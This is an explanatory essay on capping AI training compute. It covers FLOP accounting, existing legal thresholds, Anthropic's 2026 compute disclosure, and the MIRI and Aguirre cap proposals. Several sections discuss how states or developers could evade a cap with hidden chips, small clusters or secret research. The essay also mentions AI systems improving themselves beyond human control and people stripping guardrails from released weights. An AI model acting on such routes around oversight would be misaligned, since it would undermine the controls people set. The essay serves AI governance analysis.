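# How safe is a cap on AI training compute set at the level of today's frontier models?

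## What a compute cap limits and where today's models stand

A compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Several proposals for preventing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task, rely on such a cap. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so limiting the size of a run should also limit what the model can do. Many of the caps under discussion lie between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, roughly the range in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI train their largest models. How much protection a cap in that range gives depends on what someone could build without exceeding it, both now and after some years of better methods.

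### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication inside a chip. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A cap limits the total number of operations, and a small cluster of chips running for a year can reach the same total as a large one running for a month.

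For a language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate that total. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. The other is the count of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters after the prediction costs about 4 more. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

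training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token, so the formula counts only the active parameters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

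When a developer keeps a model's parameter and token counts secret, analysts can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is rated at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 95 days at full speed would total about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At a third of that speed, the run would have used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

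### Which operations count

A cap on training compute limits only some stages of a model's life. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training comes next and is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. During this stage, the model learns to reason at length, use tools and follow instructions. Training compute is the total used in both stages, although many published estimates cover only pretraining. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for what to include. The EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

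Whether a cap counts post-training mattered little when post-training used little compute, but it matters more now. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training. That comparison covers only the final training run. Including experiments, GPT-5's development probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A cap on the final run would not limit those experiments.

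A training cap also doesn't limit inference, the running of a finished model. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from Llama 3.1-405B takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP. Training the model took as much compute as some 47 billion such answers, a total that 300 million users asking one question a day would reach in about five months. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that letting AI agents use more compute on a task before cutting them off changes the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Two people running the same model may therefore get quite different capabilities from it, depending on how much inference compute they use.

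### Why the rule is about compute at all

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the main reason to limit training compute rather than the dangerous capabilities people fear. Developers can calculate a model's training compute beforehand from the planned number of parameters and tokens, but they can learn its capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain.

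Outsiders can also check compliance with a compute cap, because training requires chips that inspectors can count. By MIRI's figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips running at their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. At a third of that speed, the run would take six years. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be hard to hide or to start by mistake, since it would take at least 200,000 chips, as an Epoch AI researcher told Transformer.

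Training compute tracks capability only loosely. Extra compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fairly smoothly, but abilities improve less evenly. During the development of GPT-3, the smaller versions could hardly add or multiply, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses this example to show how hard such jumps are to foresee. Better data or a better algorithm can also make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. For reasons like these, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer evaluation, then choosing safeguards based on the evaluation's results.

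### Models and legal lines on one scale

Existing law follows that recommendation. The table puts the best-known legal lines beside some models whose training compute is public or open to estimate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 | Versions of GPT-3 that begin to do arithmetic | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Most large models with downloadable weights, up to 2024 | Epoch AI |
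| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, pretraining only | Parameters and tokens |
| About 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3 | MIRI |
| About 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights | MIRI |
| **10^25** | **EU AI Act: line for "systemic risk"** | **Law** |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | Epoch AI, from chips and time |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens |
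| 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| **10^26** | **California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act** | **Law** |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | xAI's Grok-3 | *Compute-intensive models*, from a cluster of 100,000 H100s |
| 10^27 | A run that would occupy at least 200,000 chips | Transformer |

Grok-3 took about two orders of magnitude (100 times) more compute to train than DeepSeek-R1, though the two models came out within a month of each other in early 2025. The difference in cost is similar. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which a university or a small company could afford.

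Companies that cross the legal compute thresholds take on duties such as reporting and evaluation, but none of the thresholds prohibits a training run. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order. The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule that the government later withdrew, used the same threshold to define "controlled models". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use it to define frontier models, whose developers must meet safety obligations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*.

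Developers have routinely crossed the lower line. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, with another 22 that it could not rule out, and Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A cap at 10^25 would have stopped all 33, so a number that works well as a reporting threshold may work badly as a cap, and vice versa. A reporting threshold set slightly too low creates paperwork for some harmless models, whereas a cap set slightly too high permits what it was meant to prevent, and one set too low takes away useful models. MIRI accepts much of that loss in its draft agreement, which prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, below all the frontier models in the table.

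### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. Until then, most people who followed the subject would have placed the newest frontier models above 10^26 FLOP, near Grok-3 or beyond. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same as Kaplan on social media and added that in many cases the figure was considerably lower. He later clarified that it includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Otherwise, the figure could have left out a very large post-training run.

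Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capability more to better algorithms than to bigger runs. 机器之心 reports him as also saying that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. But on his account, the strength of a model is now less closely tied to the size of a single run.

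McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site IT Home in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The company believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of theirs. The disclosure has some credibility because a developer with an interest in light regulation would be unlikely to volunteer it. However, the figures also advertise Anthropic's efficiency to customers and investors.

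The statement gives no training compute total for any model. "Most" allows exceptions, which could well be the largest and strongest models, Mythos and Fable. The statement covers only released models, and Anthropic also uses stronger ones internally. It also doesn't include how much compute OpenAI, Google or xAI use for a training run.

Outsiders fill these gaps with guesses that differ by large factors and that nobody outside Anthropic can check. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, but labels the number speculative and thinks the true figure probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the economics of large models, had assumed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, he revised his assumptions in a reply to backslashN. He now supposes about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion,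 and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120. With the formula, that gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of his old figure. He assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a still larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

Part of Nesov's correction was to assume 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. Nvidia's chips have usually performed twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and he puts the ratio at 4.4 for the new Rubin generation. If a cap counted all operations alike, a developer training in 8-bit would therefore reach it sooner than one training in 16-bit with the same chips and schedule. MIRI says a treaty would still have to settle how to count operations, among other things.

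Outside estimates may also be systematically too high. When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. Tested on models with known totals, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method overestimates compute for any developer that gets unusually good performance from each operation, which may explain the DeepSeek error. Epoch declined to apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro largely for this reason, and does not use it for reasoning models at all. If Anthropic is as efficient as it believes, public estimates of Claude's compute were bound to be too high.

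### The safety margin

The safety of a cap depends on the distance between the compute it allows and the compute at which danger begins. Call the first C_cap. Call the second C_danger: the least training compute with which anyone could produce a dangerous model, using the methods available at the time. The safety margin is their ratio:

safety margin = C_danger / C_cap

If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP and the cap is 10^25, the margin is 100, or two orders of magnitude. With danger at 2 × 10^26 and a cap of 10^26, the margin is only 2, about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and a developer could use it up by secretly doubling a run's compute. At a margin of 1 or less, a run that complies with the cap can produce a dangerous model.

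Negotiators choose C_cap without knowing C_danger, which falls as algorithms and data improve, because a given amount of compute then produces more capability. Researchers measure this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26. In his guesses about Claude, Nesov puts the improvements that arrived in 2026, after the pretraining of Fable 5.0, at about a factor of three. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could now train a model of the same level with 10^26, under a cap that would have ruled out the original.

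A cap holds down training compute and leaves the other factor free, unless the same agreement also restricts research. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, C_danger divides by g each year, and after t years

safety margin = (C_danger today / C_cap) / g^t

Estimates of the yearly factor differ. MIRI cites an older estimate of about 3, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6. A margin of 100 lasts a little over four years at a factor of 3 and about two and a half years at 6. A margin of 10 lasts about two years at 3 and fifteen months at 6, and setting the cap ten times lower adds that same amount of time whatever the initial margin.

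The starting value of C_danger is the harder of the two unknowns. MIRI states that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or anything else comparably dangerous. The scaling laws that companies use to plan training runs don't give this number, because they predict loss, and no one has a reliable way to infer from a model's loss what it could do to the world. Scaling laws also hold only when algorithms and data quality stay fixed, which they don't in practice.

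Experience with existing models gives at best a lower bound on C_danger. When MIRI published its reasoning, it held that the frontier models of the day were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. If that was right, C_danger was then above the compute used to train those models, but the bound applies only to the training methods of the time. Training Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the techniques of early 2025 did not produce a catastrophe, which is little evidence about the same amount of compute used with the techniques of late 2026. Anthropic's disclosure lowers the bound further. Someone who believed Nesov's earlier figure could have reasoned that 3 × 10^26 FLOP had produced only an Opus 4 model, so a cap at 10^26 was a factor of three below a level already known to be tolerable. On his revised figure, the same model took about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cap is above that level.

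## The case for a cap well below present models

If nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, one response is to set the cap far below existing models. This idea dates from at least November 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, released that March, had taken about twenty times as much. The ban would have applied to GPT-4 because it covered possession and use as well as development. Developers above 10^21 FLOP would have had to accept safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Miotti expected both thresholds to fall as algorithms improved, and wanted governments to meet in Geneva every year to review them.

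Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a much longer agreement around the same number in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft is the most detailed proposal for a low cap.

### The rules

The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to show the coalition's technical body the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. An earlier version of the rules, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated a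 run as approved if the inspecting agency did not respond within thirty days. The later draft does not include this provision.

Unlike Miotti, MIRI would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable. The draft instead limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, a developer could train Llama 3.1-405B on about 41 billion more tokens, a quarter of one per cent of the number it has already been trained on. DeepSeek-V3 uses fewer parameters per token, so it could be trained on about 450 billion more, or 3 per cent. The limit would therefore allow ordinary fine-tuning. However, it applies to each run separately, so negotiators would also need a rule for adding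 up successive runs on the same model.

The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoed them. The draft also addresses one of the open questions about counting by proposing to use the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations, so a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gets no extra allowance.

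The last set of rules restricts research. Coalition members would prohibit or closely monitor work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which would start with the major methods known when the agreement took effect. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

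### Why 10^24

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Its argument for a low cap starts from the fact that nobody knows how much training compute it takes to make AI dangerous. That uncertainty alone doesn't favour a low cap, since danger could just as well begin far above any training run now planned.

The second premise is that present models seem close to some of the abilities people fear. By November 2025, when MIRI was writing, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up development inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This makes it harder to assume that several more orders of magnitude of training compute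 would be safe, though none of it is direct evidence about superintelligence.

Third, any treaty will arrive late. MIRI assumed its agreement would take one or two years to come into force. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI cites, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time MIRI was writing. At a sixfold yearly gain, the range is 6 to 36 × 10^24 FLOP, and the top end is nearly the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. MIRI has since suggested that the rate at which others catch up with the frontier might be 60-fold. A cap set below the frontier at the time it is chosen may therefore permit models close to that frontier by the time it takes effect.

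Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If training became three times as efficient over the following year, a developer could already train an equally good model with 10^24 FLOP and stay within the cap. Yet MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same thresholds. Anyone who accepted the reasoning of November 2025 should now want a cap no more than a third as high.

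The fourth premise is that a cap set too high is harder to correct than one set too low. A cap that is too low delays the benefits of better models, but the technical body can raise it. If the cap is too high, someone may train a dangerous model without breaking any rule, and lowering the cap afterwards doesn't remove the model. Governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

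One can write the comparison as an inequality. Suppose that raising the cap brings benefits worth V and adds Δp to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost L. Raising it is worthwhile only if

V > Δp × L

MIRI takes L to be human extinction, so even a small Δp outweighs a large V. A critic can accept that and still argue that Δp is close to zero between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because companies have trained many models in and above that range without catastrophe. But as with Grok-3, that record covers only the methods used at the time.

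The inequality also doesn't determine the figure of 10^24. Someone who thinks L is practically unlimited could use it to argue for 10^23, or for no training at all. The number is a judgement. Scher and colleagues expect models at 10^24 FLOP to be safe with current algorithms, and they want some room for those algorithms to improve. MIRI describes the result as "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. It also gambles that 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold, will still be too little whatever people discover in secret afterwards.

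MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, which it hopes lies above the present frontier. It recommends a cap below that frontier because it can't tell how far above it the danger lies. Freezing AI at its present level is not a goal in itself for MIRI, as it might be for someone worried mainly about jobs.

A reader of the note warned that regulators would find 10^24 extreme, since the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's is a hundred times higher. He thought the EU and California had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility, and MIRI replied that it had focused on the safety analysis. Both thresholds trigger reporting and do not cap training, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

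Anthropic's disclosure helps the case for a low cap. In late 2025, the largest training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times MIRI's cap. If some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, the frontier is less than 100 times the cap. Delay also does harm that changing the cap's level can't undo. The draft lets people keep existing models, so every model released before it takes effect stays in use, with whatever dangerous abilities it has.

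### The 16-chip limit

To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors can check that nobody is using it for forbidden training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 730 days, which is MIRI's figure. At half that speed, it takes four years. Scher and colleagues also give two years for chips running at half their peak speed, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

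The table gives the times for clusters of other sizes at the full 16-bit rate, and the date by which Scher and colleagues hope to have those clusters registered. The 10^23 FLOP column uses the same division.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10^22 FLOP | Days to 10^23 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
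| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 73 | 731 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 | 1,169 | 11,691 | Never |

The chip limit protects the main cap fairly well. Someone with 16 undeclared chips would need years to reach the cap with a single model, which would by then be out of date by the standards of anyone still making progress. The chip limit protects the post-training limit much less. The same 16 chips could put 10^23 FLOP into an existing model in 73 days, or five months at half speed, and then carry on past the post-training limit without any inspector knowing. This may be the easier route to a dangerous system, since the existing models people could modify include some trained with far more compute than the cap allows.

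A training run could also finish before the coalition finds the cluster running it. A cluster of 90 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 130 days at full speed, but the coalition expects to take up to two years to find clusters of that size.

One reader of the draft thought the 16-chip limit was too strict. He noted that the largest training runs took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had caused no catastrophe, and that 16 chips running at half capacity would need nearly 2,000 years to match one. He proposed a limit of 64 chips, which would take about 50 years to reach the frontier even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. The drafting team replied that most of the disagreement came from the training cap, which at 10^24 FLOP is 1/500 of the run he had in mind. It added that he should have assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which halves his times.

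On the team's assumptions, 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, too short a wait to deter anyone. The reader's calculation is also out of date. If 10^26 FLOP is now enough to train a frontier model, his 64 chips would get there in ten years instead of 50, assuming the same tenfold gain in efficiency.

### Small clusters and hidden chips

A low cap is harder to police than a high one. A four-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 10,000 H100s at full speed, while one of 10^24 FLOP needs about 100. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can find a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably, and it gave ease of monitoring little weight when choosing its thresholds.

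A reader replying to MIRI argued that if superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 27 hours, no inspectorate could prevent it, so the plan should not depend on doing so. This puts a practical lower limit on any cap, because below some level, reducing it further catches more harmless users and hardly any more cheats.

A cap at 10^24 is hard to enforce, but that doesn't defeat the case for it. A government that can find only clusters above 1,000 chips can still stop almost all the runs that a high cap would stop. The lower cap also bans smaller runs, and law-abiding companies and universities will obey it, though a determined cheat may evade it on a small scale. The lower cap becomes harmful if governments assume that no one could have exceeded it.

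Larger violations depend on how many chips inspectors miss. Aaron Scher of MIRI guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, for instance because owners hid them before the agreement began. If one government gathered 10,000 in one place, it could pass MIRI's cap in little more than a day and reach 10^26 FLOP in four months. With 500,000 it could reach 10^27 in about three weeks. Scher expects the number of hidden chips to fall as they wear out and inspectors find more of them, and chips in a single large cluster are much easier to detect than the same chips in many small ones. Still, even 10,000 chips would be enough to break every cap now under discussion, so lowering the cap does little against a state with hidden chips.

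### Limits on research

The draft would have to last for decades if making superintelligence safe takes that long. No cap can stay effective through decades of ordinary algorithmic progress by itself. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, setting the cap at 10^24 instead of 10^26 adds only about four years, and after twenty years training would be some 3.5 billion times as efficient. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An approach outside deep learning might need far less compute still.

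On current evidence, letting finished models think for longer is a smaller worry for the cap. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project from MIRI's fellowship programme, found that a model with a tenth of the training compute needed roughly 25 times as much inference to match the larger one, and that the gains from extra inference levelled off.

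The low cap therefore depends on research limits, which are the least finished part of the proposal. Scher wrote in November 2025 that MIRI had neither a working definition of restricted research nor a settled way to verify that people had stopped doing it. Controlling chips would not be enough to enforce these limits. He cites early work finding that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments, and that a similar share needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Researchers could have made most of these discoveries on hardware that the agreement leaves unmonitored.

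Scher gives two reasons for optimism. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers have to test them at scale, and the list of approved techniques would expose anyone who tried this on monitored chips. Second, there are few people to watch. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. The coalition could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in their companies, much as American regulators keep resident inspectors at nuclear power plants.

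Scher roughly guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would still improve at about a third of the present rate. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, they would then improve about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, secret research would take twelve or thirteen years to make an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP as powerful as a run of 10^24 with the methods known at the start. If algorithms now improve sixfold a year, it would take less than eight years. Scher acknowledges that governments might need to slow research further. He also expects verification to become harder once AI systems can do the research themselves, because tracking a few hundred people would no longer be enough.

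## The case for a cap at or just above present models

A cap can also be set just above the frontier, so that it blocks the next generation of models but allows present ones. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. When he published the essay in March 2025, no known model had used that much training compute, and Grok-3 had used a little under half.

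### Aguirre's two limits

The limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation behind any output of an AI model, including both training and producing the answer. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model has to count the original training too, and anyone who trains a small model on a larger one's outputs has to count the larger model's computation. Trial runs that people look at and discard don't count.

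A separate limit of 10^20 FLOP per second applies to how fast a model, or a system of connected models, may run. By Aguirre's rough conversion, that equals about 100,000 H100 chips, the number in the xAI cluster that trained Grok-3. A system running at this speed would use up the whole 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

The cap on total compute is meant to keep models from becoming too capable, and the speed limit is meant to keep them from acting faster than people can supervise. To illustrate the second problem, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He expects the two limits together to prevent a runaway, in which AI systems improve themselves until nobody can control them.

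He doesn't expect the caps to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He thinks a compute limit probably won't stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. To prevent such an AGI, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even when they weren't at fault. Models at least ten times below the caps could be exempt from strict liability. The exemption could cover models trained with up to 10^26 FLOP, so some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 might now qualify, unless the compute used to produce their synthetic data put them over that limit.

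Aguirre calls both numbers adjustable and expects to have to tighten them. He cites a study that found the compute needed to reach a given level of image-recognition performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable AI systems became more compute-efficient as fast, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Cheaper chips would also bring ever smaller clusters within the rules. An international agency could lower the cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety.

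### Reasons for holding the line at the frontier

People already live with models below such a cap. Developers have released dozens of models above 10^25 FLOP since GPT-4 in March 2023, and none has caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. A lower cap would not remove whatever risk these models carry, since even MIRI would leave them in use.

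A cap at the frontier takes no product away from anyone and lets developers keep improving models of the present size. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought GPT-4 and its contemporaries were enough for 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Webb assumed that developers would keep refining and fine-tuning models of that size, which could also make a model under the cap dangerous.

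Very large training runs are also hard to hide. Aguirre expects that enforcement would need only a handful of companies to cooperate, because one firm, TSMC, makes most of the relevant chips and another, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. Manufacturers could build locks into each chip to restrict which others it can connect to, or to shut it down unless a regulator renews its licence.

Someone with 10,000 hidden H100s could pass MIRI's cap in little more than a day, but would need more than three years to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP. This comparison makes the higher cap look safer than it is, because the hidden chips can do the same work under either cap, and the higher one also lets everyone else legally do a run of 10^26 FLOP.

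Governments should find it easier to agree on a cap if nobody has to give up existing models. In Aguirre's plan, the United States would first ask its own companies, and anyone using American chips, to pause runs above 10^27 FLOP. It would then negotiate with other countries and could lift the pause if they refused to join. In March 2025, this would have required the companies to cancel planned runs but not to withdraw any existing model.

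A plain halt is also simpler to design than a system for approving further progress. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the halt "red-lighting". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects it would be hard for several countries to evaluate and approve new models together without sharing their algorithms and other secrets. A halt could therefore start sooner, leaving companies less time to train larger models beforehand.

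### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic has imposed a short hold of this kind on itself. On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better security and better alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). It wanted time to improve both, and in particular to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

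Anthropic will extend the hold if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's current models stay on sale. It has moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

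OpenAI has also held back a run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. The company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

Neither company has adopted a compute cap. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anthropic will resume training when it judges its safety work good enough, whatever the size of the run. If Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in backslashN's thread is right, Aguirre's cap would forbid the postponed run.

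Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's paragraph on LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that the company was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. That transfer may matter more than the six weeks. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, they improve by 14 to 23 per cent in six weeks, so the same run would produce a slightly stronger model in January than in November. Moving researchers away from capabilities work slows that improvement.

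### What the record of safe use covers

A permanent cap at the frontier needs more support than a six-week delay, and the record of safe use is short. Suppose that models of the present kind cause catastrophes at a constant rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is

e^(−λT)

If catastrophes occur at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls below 5 per cent only when λ is greater than about 3/T. GPT-4 came out 3.7 years ago, so the threshold is a rate of about 0.8 a year, or a 55 per cent chance of catastrophe in any one year. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the absence of a catastrophe since GPT-4 rules out only risks above that level. For a model released six months ago, it rules out practically nothing. Capability tests and the judgments of evaluators like METR, a non-profit that reviews AI companies' claims about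 risk, are better grounds for thinking present models tolerable. But a judgment about one model doesn't apply to every model trained with the same compute.

The record also depends on how developers released their models. Amodei points out that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. A compute cap doesn't require any, so a careless developer could train a model with the same 10^26 FLOP and publish its weights. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrails they can.

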